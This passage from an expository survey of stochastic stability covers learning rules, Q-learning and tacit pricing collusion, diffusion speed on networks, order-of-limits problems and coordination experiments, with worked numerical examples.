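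Once all the hypotheses are roughly right, a player will discard one only after an unlucky sample. Foster and Young proved that the players are close to an equilibrium of the repeated game nearly all the time if their replies are close enough to optimal, their tests strict enough and their samples large enough. This holds for every finite game, but the rule does not favour any particular equilibrium.

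Yang and Wu (2025) added a way of selecting one in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*. In their model, a player whose hypothesis has passed the test may still replace it, with probability

ξ^f(U),

where U is the payoff the player expects, f is a positive, increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that tends to zero. Dissatisfied players therefore explore more often. The tests must also become more reliable as ξ falls, so that a wrong verdict is rarer than exploration by all the players at once. This takes longer samples, whose length grows like the logarithm of 1/ξ.

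Without exploration or wrong verdicts, the process rests at every state in which each player's hypothesis is close to what the others do. These states include mixed equilibria, which are fragile under best reply. One player's exploration is enough to leave such a state. That player may adopt a hypothesis so far off that the resulting behaviour contradicts everyone else's hypotheses. All the players then reject their hypotheses and draw new ones, which can take them to any other resting state without further exploration or wrong verdicts.

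The resistance of leaving a state is therefore the lowest value of f(U) among the players, wherever the process goes next. A tree contains one exit from every state except its root, so the tree with the least total resistance is rooted at a state with the highest exit resistance. The stochastically stable states are those that maximise the lowest f(U). If all players have the same f, these are the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player gets the most.

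With f(U) = U in the original stag hunt, leaving all Stag has a resistance of about 3, while leaving all Hare or the mixed equilibrium has a resistance of about 2, so the players end up at all Stag. In the marriage example, the spouses end up with joint ownership, which gives each of them a payoff of 3, whereas sole ownership gives one of them only 1.

A player can gain by being harder to satisfy. In one of Yang and Wu's examples, two people want to spend the evening together. At the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and at the football the payoffs are reversed. With f(U) = U for both, the two outings are tied. If the second person uses U − 0.1 instead, the lower of the two players' values falls to 0.9 at the opera but stays at 1 at the football, so only the football is stochastically stable. The second person gets the preferred outing by being slightly more likely to abandon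 the other one.

The theorem applies to general finite games, but its equilibria are approximate. It also requires small tolerances, a fine grid of possible hypotheses and enough variety in the players' possible responses. Wang and Wu extended it to games in which the situation changes from stage to stage and players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. They applied the result to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price.

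When such firms meet repeatedly and remember recent signals, they can sustain high profits by punishing anyone who produces too much. The competitive outcome is still an equilibrium, but it gives the worst-off firm less, so the learning rule does not select it. Wang and Wu proved that if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals, and the learning parameters are suitable, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the one-period Cournot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly, even though the rule does not require them to maximise joint profit.

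### Aspirations and noisy payoffs

In Young's trial-and-error rule, any change in payoff can change a player's mood, so random variation in payoffs would cause constant false alarms. Chasparis (2025) analyses a rule that is less sensitive to such noise in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*. Each player keeps a probability for every action and an aspiration level, which is a slowly moving average of past payoffs. After each round, the probability x of the action just played rises to

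x + ε(1 − x)φ,

where ε is now a step size. The strength φ equals the measured payoff if that payoff is at least as high as the aspiration level. After a disappointing payoff φ is smaller, but never below a small positive floor. With a small probability λ, a player ignores these probabilities and picks an action at random.

Suppose a player has settled on one action, tries another by mistake and gets a payoff of 3, more than before. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of repeating the new action is 30 per cent after one use, 51 per cent after two in a row and 66 per cent after three. The chance that the player repeats it every time until it becomes a firm habit is about 4 per cent. If the payoff is 2, still an improvement, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. If the payoff is disappointing and φ drops to a floor of 0.5, the chance is below one in a trillion.

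As the step size shrinks, these differences grow without limit, and the resistance of moves that lower a player's payoff becomes much higher than that of moves that raise it. Chasparis first lets λ tend to zero, which leaves only states in which each player always repeats a single action. If the step size is small enough and the noise is small and bounded, the stochastically stable states are pure Nash equilibria. The proof covers weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, and the path to equilibrium may use any move that raises the player's payoff, not only best replies. Selecting an efficient equilibrium requires further conditions on the game.

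### Writing the game for the machines

Social scientists usually take the game as given and ask how people learn to play it. Engineers who coordinate robots or sensors can choose both the payoffs and the learning rule. They can turn the task into a potential game whose potential is the performance of the whole system. If the machines then revise one at a time by logit choice, a rule engineers call log-linear learning, they will spend most of their time at the best arrangement when the noise is weak. Each machine needs only its own payoffs, so no central computer has to plan the arrangement.

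For example, two robots can together move a heavy load worth 5, or each can separately move a light load worth 2. A robot that tries to move the heavy load by itself achieves nothing. If the robots share the value of the heavy load equally, each gets 2.5. A robot then loses 0.5 if only it switches from the heavy load to a light one, and 2 if only it switches from a light load to the heavy one. Logit choice therefore selects the light loads, although they are worth only 4 in total.

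The designer can instead give each robot its marginal contribution, the amount the total would fall without it. This is 5 for each robot at the heavy load and 2 at a light load. When one robot switches, its payoff changes by the same amount as the total, so the total is a potential. The robots now spend exp(1/η) times as long at the heavy load as at the light loads, or about 55 times as long when η = 0.25. The payoffs at the heavy load add up to 10, twice the value of the work, but this requires no extra money because the payoffs are only numbers in a program.

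Revising one at a time requires coordination that real machines may lack, and the result can fail when agents revise simultaneously. Suppose two robots patrol two areas worth 3 and 2, and an area counts only once if both patrol it, so they do best by splitting up. If both are in the same area and revise at once, they both move to the other area, and they can keep moving together forever. Under logit choice in every period, leaving a split has a resistance of 2, and so does leaving this cycle. The robots therefore duplicate each other's work for a share of the time that stays positive as the noise vanishes.

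Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma (2012) showed how to relax three of the standard assumptions while keeping only the potential maximisers stochastically stable:

- **One revision at a time.** Machines may decide independently when to revise, provided that each does so rarely enough. The probability of revising must shrink fast enough as the noise vanishes, so that simultaneous revisions are rare even compared with mistakes.
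- **Free choice among all actions.** A robot may be able to reach only neighbouring positions. It then picks one available move at random and uses logit choice to compare it with staying put. Every move must be reversible, and some series of moves must connect any two positions.
- **Knowledge of payoffs from untried actions.** A machine can try an action and compare the payoff it receives with the previous one. Such trials must also become rare fast enough.

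These variants generally lose the exact formula for the stationary distribution, so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

### Q-learning as exploration vanishes

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm that also learns from its own payoffs. In its simplest form, it keeps an estimate, or Q-value, for each action. After an action, the algorithm updates that action's estimate to

(1 − α)Q + α(payoff + δ × the highest current Q-value),

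where α is the learning rate and δ the weight on the future. Usually it plays the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it explores another. Economists study such algorithms because firms that let them set prices might end up colluding without any agreement.

Dolgopolov (2024) studied a class of such algorithms in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* and took the limit as exploration vanishes. A closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. The case α = 1 and δ = 0, in which each estimate is the last payoff from that action, shows how such a condition arises.

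Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, and S from cooperating alone. When both players cooperate, they estimate a payoff of R for cooperating and P for defecting. If one explores by defecting, the partner gets S and stops cooperating, and after a few rounds both defect. When both defect, they estimate a payoff of P for defecting and S for cooperating. A player who cooperates alone gets S and learns nothing new, so both must cooperate in the same round to escape mutual defection.

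Under ε-greedy exploration, the algorithm explores with the same small probability whatever its estimates are. Cooperation then takes one mistake to leave and defection takes two, so mutual defection is stochastically stable. Under Boltzmann exploration, which is logit choice applied to the estimates, the resistance of a mistake is the gap between the two estimates. Leaving cooperation has a resistance of R − P, while leaving defection has a resistance of 2(P − S). Mutual cooperation is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome if

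R − P > 2(P − S).

With the usual payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both sides equal 2 and both outcomes are stable. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4, only cooperation is stable. The players cooperate because their low estimate for defection makes them unlikely to try it. Fear of punishment plays no role, since they remember the previous round only through their estimates.

A lower learning rate changes the counts, because a single success no longer replaces the old estimate. With α = 0.1, a payoff of 5 raises an estimate of 1 for defection only to 1.4. If the partner otherwise cooperates and R = 3, defection needs seven of these successes to have the higher estimate. Under ε-greedy exploration, the successes can occur one at a time, with the players returning to rest in between, so they form a chain of steps, each with a resistance of 1.

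Xu and Zhao (2024) generalised the ε-greedy result in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*. They considered auctions, the Prisoner's Dilemma and pricing games in which the cheaper firm wins the whole market, for any learning rate and any δ below 1. Without exploration, the algorithms can get stuck at any common price. With vanishing exploration, only a state in which both choose the competitive price is stochastically stable. A chain of single mistakes leads to it from every other resting state, but leaving it takes at least two mistakes at once.

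Xu and Zhao order the states mainly by the firms' estimates of what each price earns, because prices themselves may fall and then rise again. A firm that undercuts its rival may find that a very low price earns less than it had estimated, and both firms may then return to higher prices. But each time a firm abandons a low price in this way, its estimate for that price has fallen. Xu and Zhao show that some single mistake always leads to a lower state in this order. Their theorem assumes a finite grid of estimates. It does not cover Boltzmann exploration, for which they accept Dolgopolov's finding that cooperation can be stable. They dispute Dolgopolov's more general claim that the algorithm without exploration always settles at a single state in games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies, and give a counterexample with tied payoffs.

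Algorithms that condition their choice on the previous round can also learn to reward and punish, but there are fewer proofs about them. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which a Q-learning algorithm playing against itself learns to cooperate. Some of these restrict the algorithm's initial estimates, whereas a stochastically stable outcome does not depend on the starting point. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) found in simulations that Q-learners cooperated under narrower conditions than stochastic stability implies.

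Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) keep exploration constant in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, arguing that algorithms in real markets must continue to adapt. With a memory of one round, each player has 16 strategies, so there are 256 pairs. They proved that, for a small enough learning rate, all pairs in which each strategy is a best reply to some opposing strategy belong to a single recurrent set, so the players never settle permanently on one pair. It is still a conjecture that the share of time they spend at each pair converges.

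Meylahn and Schäfer predict when players will spend more time cooperating than defecting by comparing the gaps between the estimates at different equilibria, since chance can reverse a small gap more easily. The main candidate for a cooperative equilibrium is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. The comparison is a heuristic, but it classified their simulations well, with accuracy scores (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.95.

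## Does the limit describe what happens in finite time and with real noise?

Stochastic stability describes behavior over an infinite horizon as noise tends to zero, whereas a real population has limited time and makes mistakes at a positive rate. The two limits also conflict, because rarer mistakes concentrate the long-run distribution more on the stochastically stable equilibria but lengthen the time a population can first spend at an equilibrium that is not stochastically stable.

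### How long the wait can be

With 100 stag hunters and uniform mistakes, moving from all Stag to all Hare takes 34 mistakes, so the expected wait grows like ε⁻³⁴ as ε shrinks. If all the hunters revise in every period, at least 34 of them must err in the same period, or at least 67 in a population of 200.

| Mistake probability ε | Expected wait, 100 hunters | Expected wait, 200 hunters |
|---|---|---|
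| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ periods | 7 × 10¹⁸ periods |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴¹ periods | 3 × 10⁸⁰ periods |

If a period is a day, the shortest of these waits is about 39 million years, even though hunters get one choice in ten wrong.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised that a population could take too long to reach the equilibrium selected in the limit. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. So many people use it that individuals experimenting independently would not replace it within any reasonable time, even if theory favoured another layout.

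Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that whether the limit describes behaviour in finite time depends on who meets whom. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the starting point determines behaviour far into the future, but when people meet only a few neighbours, the population can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly.

### Spread around a ring

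Suppose ten stag hunters stand in a ring, numbered in order, and each interacts only with the two next to them. Because Hare is risk dominant, Stag is the better reply only if both neighbours hunt stag. The hunters revise their choices one at a time in random order, and hunter 5 picks Hare by mistake.

| Event | Hare hunters afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hunter 5 errs | 5 |
| Hunter 6 revises, sees one neighbour of each kind and switches | 5 and 6 |
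| Hunters 4 and 7 revise | 4 to 7 |
| Hunters 3 and 8 revise | 3 to 8 |
| Hunters 2 and 9 revise | 2 to 9 |
| Hunters 1 and 10 revise | All ten |

Only the second step is uncertain. Hunter 5 still has two neighbours who hunt stag, and would return to Stag if he revised first. But hunters 4 and 6 are each as likely as hunter 5 to revise first, so the mistake begins to spread with probability two thirds. Once two adjacent hunters have chosen Hare, each has a reason to keep choosing it because the other does.

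If everyone revises at the same moment, hunter 5 returns to Stag as hunters 4 and 6 leave it. On a ring with an even number of hunters, the population eventually alternates between two mixed patterns. Two adjacent mistakes are enough to prevent this.

Returning from all Hare to all Stag is much harder. Two adjacent hare hunters never switch back without a mistake, so mistakes must break up every adjacent pair. In a ring of 100 players, that takes at least 50 mistakes, while leaving all Stag takes only one.

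The wait is also short. Suppose that each of 100 hunters revises once per period on average and errs with probability 0.01. The hunters then make about one mistake per period, and hare hunting spreads from each mistake by about one hunter per period in each direction. Half the ring hunts hare after roughly ten periods. A longer ring produces proportionally more mistakes, and hare hunting spreads from them simultaneously, so the wait hardly depends on the number of hunters.

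Neighbourhoods must be small for this to work. With ten neighbours on either side, a hunter switches to Hare only after seeing seven hare hunters, so the wait is of order ε⁻⁷. The wait still does not increase with the size of the ring, but it can be very long when mistakes are rare.

Local play also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection about mistake rates. Suppose that mistakes have probability ε near all Hare but only ε² near all Stag, where people earn more. When all 100 hunters meet each other, leaving all Stag now has a resistance of 68, compared with 67 for leaving all Hare, so the prediction changes to Stag. On the ring with two neighbours, leaving all Stag has a resistance of only 2, compared with at least 50 for leaving all Hare, so the prediction stays Hare. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general argument that if a strategy can spread from a small group,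 making mistakes in its favour rarer by a fixed power does not change which strategy is selected in a large enough population.

But a ring does not always give the same prediction as a population in which everyone meets. In the earlier game with strategies A, B and C, random meetings and uniform mistakes selected all B. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a player with one B neighbour and one C neighbour earns 6.5 from playing C and 6 from playing B, so a single C player can take over a population of B players. No single mistake can undo all C in a ring of five or more players, so the prediction there is all C. Weidenholzer shows the same kind of reversal in Young's three-strategy example. In games with more strategies, different conventions can coexist around the ring.

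### Which networks are slow

A ring is an unusual network, so suppose instead that every hunter has four neighbours, receives the sum of the payoffs from meeting them, and follows logit choice. As before, the potential V counts 2 for each pair of neighbours who both hunt hare and 1 for each pair who both hunt stag. To leave all Stag, the population must first pass through states with lower V. If D is the largest drop in V along the easiest route, the wait grows roughly like exp(D/η) as the noise η weakens.

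In a large network whose links are drawn at random, two neighbours of the same hunter are rarely linked to each other, so a small cluster of hare hunters usually contains no closed loops, whereas a small cluster on a square grid can contain them.

| Hare hunters in the cluster | Change in V on a grid | Change in V on a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 |
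| 4 | −4 | −7 |
| 6 | −3 | −9 |
| 9 | 0 | −12 |

On the grid, the fourth hunter can complete a square, where it has two neighbours in the cluster and would get 8 from Hare and 6 from Stag. The cluster can then grow without V falling below −6, however large the grid. On the random network, a new recruit usually has one neighbour in the cluster and three outside it, and would get 8 from Hare and 9 from Stag. Each recruit lowers V by another 1 until the cluster contains a sizeable share of the population. D therefore grows in proportion to the number of hunters, and the wait grows exponentially in that number.

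Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, proved results of this kind for several families of networks under logit choice:

- **Networks with a geography.** If people interact only within a fixed distance in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and are not packed too densely, D stays bounded as the population grows.
- **Random networks.** If everyone has at least three neighbours and the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy is small enough, D grows at least in proportion to the population. The same holds for networks in which newcomers link mainly to people who already have many links.
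- **Grids with extra long-range links.** Suppose the chance of a link falls with distance like distance⁻ʳ. If r is smaller than the number of dimensions, long links are common and D again grows at least in proportion to the population, provided the advantage is small enough. If r is larger, D can still grow, but much more slowly.

In the last case, the delay comes from small groups with many links among themselves. Montanari and Saberi (2008) explain in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, an earlier version of the work, that such groups can hold out after nearly everyone else has switched. The lower bound on D no longer grows if we require only that most people have switched.

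Long-range links have the opposite effect on epidemics. They speed up the spread of a disease by carrying it to new places, where one contact can be enough to infect someone. A lone hare hunter in a distant town won't persuade people there to hunt hare if enough of their neighbours hunt stag.

These results describe only the exponent D in the limit of weak noise. The remaining factors may also depend on the size of the population, and when mistakes are extremely rare, even the first mistake takes a very long time to occur. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about long-range links, finding that they speed up the spread of a behaviour when people sometimes adopt it before enough neighbours have done so. It also points out that the two views lead to opposite advice on how to change a network to help a behaviour spread.

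### Selection with frequent mistakes

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, asked whether the noise must be close to zero. They returned to populations in which everyone responds to everyone else, and used logit choice with a fixed level of noise. They found that the wait grows exponentially with the population when the noise is below a critical level, but has an upper limit that holds for any population size when the noise is above it.

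The stag hunt has such a threshold. Let y be the share who hunt hare. A hunter who revises picks Hare with probability

f(y) = 1/(1 + exp((1 − 3y)/η)).

If each hunter revises once per period on average, the share of hare hunters in a large population, y, changes at a rate of f(y) − y. It rises where f(y) is larger than y.

At η = 0.25, Sandholm finds three rest points, at which 2.4, 23.5 and 99.97 per cent of the population hunt hare. A population that starts with everyone hunting stag settles near the first and must reach the second by chance to get away. This takes on the order of 100,000 periods with 100 hunters, and more than 10³⁷ with 1,000.

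As η increases, the two lower rest points move towards each other and disappear at about η = 0.32, where a hunter in an all-Stag population errs in about 4.3 per cent of choices. At η = 0.35, this error rate is 5.4 per cent. There is no longer a rest point near all Stag, so a majority hunts hare after about ten periods, whether there are a thousand hunters or a million.

Even with noise as high as η = 0.35, the population ends up with 99.7 per cent hunting hare, because mistakes are much rarer at all Hare, where they lose more.

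The threshold depends on the game. Kreindler and Young measure the advantage of the risk-dominant equilibrium by how much more a lone deviator loses there than at the other equilibrium. In the stag hunt the losses are 2 and 1, so the advantage is 100 per cent. Fast selection requires more noise when the advantage is smaller, but any advantage is enough once people at the starting equilibrium err in more than about 12 per cent of choices. For an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 periods, similar to those in models of local interaction.

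Modest, fixed differences in people's tastes can have the same effect as occasional mistakes. If their tastes for one action or the other follow the right distribution, a large population behaves as if everyone used logit choice.

#### A bound for any network

The calculation above does not carry over directly to networks, where the outcome depends on who the hare hunters' neighbours are as well as how many hare hunters there are. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found a bound that holds for every arrangement.

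Suppose that each hunter has four neighbours and responds to their average behaviour, with a 5 per cent error rate at all Stag.

| Neighbours who hunt hare | Probability of choosing Hare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

When half the population hunts hare, the average share of hare hunters among a hunter's neighbours is also half, because everyone has the same number of neighbours. The average probability of choosing Hare is lowest when half the hunters have four neighbours who hunt hare and the other half have none, and even then it is about 52.4 per cent. At every lower share, the average probability also exceeds the share already hunting hare, so the expected number of hare hunters keeps rising until they are a majority.

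Kreindler and Young's formula divides 0.42 by the smallest margin above one half, which is 0.024 here, so a majority should hunt hare within about 18 periods on average. This includes the random network with four neighbours, even though the wait there grew exponentially with population size in the limit of weak noise. So the ranking of networks in that limit is a poor guide to actual waits once people err in 5 per cent of choices.

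More generally, diffusion is fast on every network where everyone has the same number of neighbours if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the advantage exceeds 83 per cent. The stag hunt meets both conditions. For networks where some people have more neighbours than others, Kreindler and Young show that the average wait is less than 80 periods if the advantage is at least 150 per cent. The stag hunt would meet this condition if a shared stag were worth no more than 2.8. These are worst-case guarantees, so diffusion on a particular network may be much faster, or may be fast under weaker conditions.

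Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, give a bound for general networks. They wanted one that holds for any structure because researchers seldom know a network precisely and its links keep changing. The bound covers networks of any size with any distribution of links, including one-way links, where one person observes another but not the reverse. It also allows people to choose between several innovations.

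#### Seeing only a few people

Limited information can speed up selection even when mistakes are rare. Suppose that each hunter looks at two people drawn at random from the whole population and chooses a best reply to what they do. Hare is the better reply if at least one of the two hunts hare, so a hunter picks Hare with probability 1 − (1 − y)². The share of hare hunters then grows at a rate of

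1 − (1 − y)² − y = y(1 − y),

which is positive whenever both strategies are in use. In a large population, Hare goes from 1 per cent to a majority in less than five periods, without any mistakes after the start. The hunters who happen to see a hare hunter overestimate how common they are, and switch.

Larger samples remove this effect. With ten observations, a hunter needs to see four hare hunters before switching, and when only 1 per cent hunt hare, that happens about twice in a million samples.

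*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines small samples with logit choice. Its selection result covers two-strategy coordination games in which one strategy is the better reply to any sample of size k that contains at least one person using it. In these games, the process has a single rest point at every positive noise level, and this point approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. Hare meets the condition when k = 2.

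Noise is still necessary, but only to produce the first few hare hunters, since nobody in an all-Stag population would otherwise see one. In a large population whose hunters err once in 10,000 choices when everyone hunts stag, a majority hunts hare after about ten periods. The wait grows like the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas it grew like ε⁻³⁴ when 100 hunters each observed the whole population. Selection can therefore be fast even when noise is very weak, but only if people judge the whole population by a couple of observations.

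Reaching a set of states quickly is of limited use if the population soon leaves it. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof therefore look for sets that the population reaches quickly and leaves slowly. Their tests use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number whose average change shows whether the process is heading towards the set. They can then show, without calculating the stationary distribution, that the time to reach the set stays bounded as the population grows.

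### Moving away from the wrong convention

In all these models, a hunter who dislikes the neighbours' behaviour can only adapt to it. If hunters can leave instead, the efficient equilibrium is more likely to emerge.

Weidenholzer describes a model by Jeffrey Ely with two islands. People meet only those on their own island, and whenever they revise, they choose both a strategy and an island. Suppose 100 hunters all live on one island and hunt hare. One of them moves to the empty island by mistake and starts hunting stag. Living alone gives a lower payoff than either equilibrium, but anyone who joins the newcomer and hunts stag gets 3 instead of 2. The others follow, so one mistake is enough to move the population away from everyone hunting hare.

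A lone hare hunter on an empty island attracts nobody, because the stag hunters already get a payoff of 3. About a third of the population must switch to Hare on the island where everyone lives to overturn Stag. The states in which everyone hunts stag together are therefore stochastically stable. The wait to reach them is of order ε⁻¹, so mobility shortens the wait as well as favoring the efficient outcome.

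This depends on one island having room for everybody. Anwar limited how many people each island can hold. With 100 hunters and room for 80 on each island, 80 stag hunters can fill one island while 20 hare hunters, unable to get in, remain on the other. Overturning Stag on the full island takes about 27 mistakes. If everyone on both islands hunts hare, introducing Stag takes only about 14 mistakes when one island has 20 inhabitants. The two conventions therefore coexist in the long run.

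If each island holds only 60, overturning Stag takes about 20 mistakes and introducing it takes about 27, so everyone ends up hunting hare. This changes when an island can hold two thirds of the population.

People may also choose their partners one by one. Weidenholzer presents a version of a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which each link costs κ to the person who forms it, and only that person receives a payoff from it. Everyone can link to as many others as they like, and total payoffs matter.

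Let κ be between 0 and 2. A hare hunter gains 2 − κ from every link and so forms all of them. A stag hunter gains 3 − κ from linking to another stag hunter, but would lose κ by linking to a hare hunter, and so avoids such links. In a large population where a share x hunt stag, Stag is therefore better when x(3 − κ) exceeds 2 − κ, or

x > (2 − κ)/(3 − κ).

This gives the usual two thirds when links are free, one half at κ = 1, and one third at κ = 1.5. Under uniform mistakes, all Hare is stochastically stable if κ < 1, and all Stag if κ > 1. Costly links help Stag because stag hunters avoid paying for meetings with hare hunters, while hare hunters pay for every meeting.

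How links form also matters. In Jackson and Watts's model, people choose links and strategies separately, and a link requires both partners' consent and imposes a cost on each. When that cost is high, both conventions are stochastically stable.

### Rare mistakes or many people

Waiting time is one reason to doubt the limit of vanishing noise. Another is that a large population with rare mistakes can behave quite differently depending on which is more extreme, the size of the population or the rarity of mistakes.

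Sandholm gives an example, based on work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, in which each strategy does better against the other than against itself.

| A player's payoff | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plays 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a population of 100 people, the only equilibrium has two thirds playing strategy 1. Each person copies a randomly met person at a rate proportional to the payoff of that person's strategy, and also switches to either strategy spontaneously at a small rate ε.

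| ε | Long-run share of time in which everyone plays 1 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.6% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 82.9% |

At ε = 10⁻⁵, the population spends most of the remaining time in states where about 68 people play strategy 1, which is close to the equilibrium. As ε tends to zero, the share of time in which everyone plays strategy 1 approaches 100%. But this state is not an equilibrium, because a single player who switched to strategy 0 would earn 2 while everyone else earned 1.

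This happens because imitators cannot copy a strategy nobody uses. Chance occasionally carries the population from the equilibrium to the state where everyone plays 1, against its usual direction of movement. The population then stays there until somebody switches spontaneously, which takes an average of 1,000 units of time at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 at ε = 10⁻⁷. When spontaneous switches are much rarer than these chance excursions, the population spends most of its time in that state.

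If the population grows instead while ε stays fixed, the excursions become exponentially rarer and the population stays near the mixed rest point. If ε then goes to zero, all the weight falls on the equilibrium with two thirds playing 1. The order of the limits therefore changes the prediction for the same game and rule.

Sandholm suggests that the large-population limit is more likely to be the relevant one in economics, where people do not experiment at rates as low as one in ten million. In biology, mutations can be that rare, so the choice of limit is less clear.

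For the stag hunt, the problem does not arise under uniform mistakes, logit choice or probit choice, because Sandholm's theorem shows that the two orders of limits give the same result for such noisy best-reply rules in two-strategy games. Under these rules, people can adopt an unused strategy as soon as it gives a higher payoff, so the population can stay in a uniform state only if that state is an equilibrium. The wait can still grow exponentially with the number of people.

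#### Many small disturbances

With more strategies and local interaction, the order of limits can matter even without imitation. In Miękisz's spatial games with a dominated strategy, a stochastically stable state is rare at any fixed low noise level once the population is large enough.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that people on a large grid follow logit choice in a potential game, and that the potential is 1 higher when everyone plays A than when everyone plays B. Then, for any fixed number of people, everyone playing A is the only stochastically stable state. Suppose also that a person among B players loses only 2 by switching to a third strategy, while a person among A players loses far more by any deviation.

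At η = 0.25, all A has exp(4), or about 55, times the weight of all B. But each person in a population of B players may be using the third strategy, which adds a little weight to the states near all B. If these deviations do not affect each other, they multiply the total weight of those states by about (1 + exp(−8))ᴺ, where N is the number of people. This factor is 1.4 with 1,000 people, and at about 12,000 people it cancels A's advantage. With 40,000 people, the population spends about 12,000 times as long near all B as near all A.

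Weaker noise raises the number of people needed for this reversal, but at any fixed noise level some population is large enough. Comparing only the uniform states does not reveal the reversal, because a large population with a fixed error rate is almost never exactly uniform. The outcome depends on how many slightly disturbed versions of each state there are and how likely each one is.

Miękisz therefore uses a second criterion, ensemble stability, in which the population size goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero. A uniform state is ensemble stable if nearly everyone follows its strategy when the limits are taken in that order. A state can be stochastically stable without being ensemble stable, so an analysis of a small population may predict the wrong behaviour for a large one.

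### Noise that does not vanish

Binmore and Samuelson argued for giving up the limit of vanishing noise. They distinguished four time spans. In the short run, a population hardly moves from where it started. In the medium run, it begins to respond to the payoffs, and in the long run it may reach an equilibrium, which still depends on the starting point. History stops mattering only in what they called the ultralong run. Stochastic stability describes the ultralong run, which takes longer to reach when there is less noise.

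In Binmore and Samuelson's 1997 model, the noise that moves people between equilibria comes mainly from frequent mistakes in learning and only slightly from rare mutations. Payoffs depend partly on luck, and people whose payoffs fall short of their aspirations drop their strategy and copy someone at random, even if the strategy was a good one. Binmore and Samuelson keep this noise at a positive level and let the population grow. Either the risk-dominant or the payoff-dominant equilibrium can then prevail, depending on the conditions.

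The stag hunt illustrates the second possibility if a shared stag is worth 3.5, which leaves Hare risk dominant. Suppose a hunter whose strategy earns π on average is disappointed with probability (3.6 − π)/4. Hunters are then disappointed 40 per cent of the time when everyone plays Hare, but only 2.5 per cent of the time when everyone plays Stag. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters is disappointed 90 per cent of the time, so Stag does not spread easily. But once Stag is established, hunters give it up so rarely that it is even harder to displace than Hare. With 100 hunters and equally rare mutations in both directions, the population spends thousands of times as long at all Stag as at all Hare.

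Best reply with uniform mistakes selects all Hare in the same game. The results differ because different things cause people to change their behaviour. A best replier at all Hare has no reason to reconsider, but the people in this model are often dissatisfied there, even though no other strategy would currently give them a higher payoff.

Even if the noise stays positive, the ultralong run can be far off. In the example, each additional hunter lengthens the wait to leave all Hare by about 30 per cent, so a large population that starts in that state will stay there for a very long time.

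## Do people behave as the models assume?

Experiments can test these models on individuals, by recording how often people make mistakes and which mistakes they make, and on whole groups, by recording whether people abandon a convention when a model predicts that they will. A rule that describes 96 per cent of individual choices may still predict the wrong outcome for the group.

### Three laboratory games

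In Zurich, groups of 20 people played a game on a circle in which each person had four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue and earned one unit of money for every neighbour who chose the same colour. Half also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half for choosing blue. The bonus was 1 unit in some groups and 3 in others. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax analysed the individual choices in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (2015), and Mäs and Helbing analysed what happened to the groups in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (2020).

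Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, also used groups of 20, but each member's payoff depended on what all the others chose. Some members earned the most if everyone chose action a, and the rest earned the most if everyone chose action b.

The third game is the contract game in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, with ten people in each of two roles. A pair earned money only if both players chose the same contract from a list of five. Players knew their own payoffs but not those of the other role.

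| Game | Groups of 20 | Rounds | Choices that were not best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on a circle | 13 | 150 | 4% |
| Two actions, everyone affects everyone | 12 | 200 | 7.6% |
| Five contracts | 5 | 200 | 6.9% |

Best reply to the previous round therefore describes most choices well. But the experimenters made this likely by telling people little more than they needed to work out a best reply and, in the last two games, by giving them only ten seconds to choose in most rounds. People with more time and information might follow another rule.

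In the last two games, people also made fewer mistakes as the rounds went by, whereas the standard models keep the mistake rate constant. If the rate keeps falling, a population may eventually stop switching. Suppose that a switch takes two mistakes in the same round and that the mistake rate in round t is proportional to 1/t. The chance of a switch then falls like 1/t². The sum of these chances over all rounds is finite, so the population switches only a finite number of times.

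### Which cost matters?

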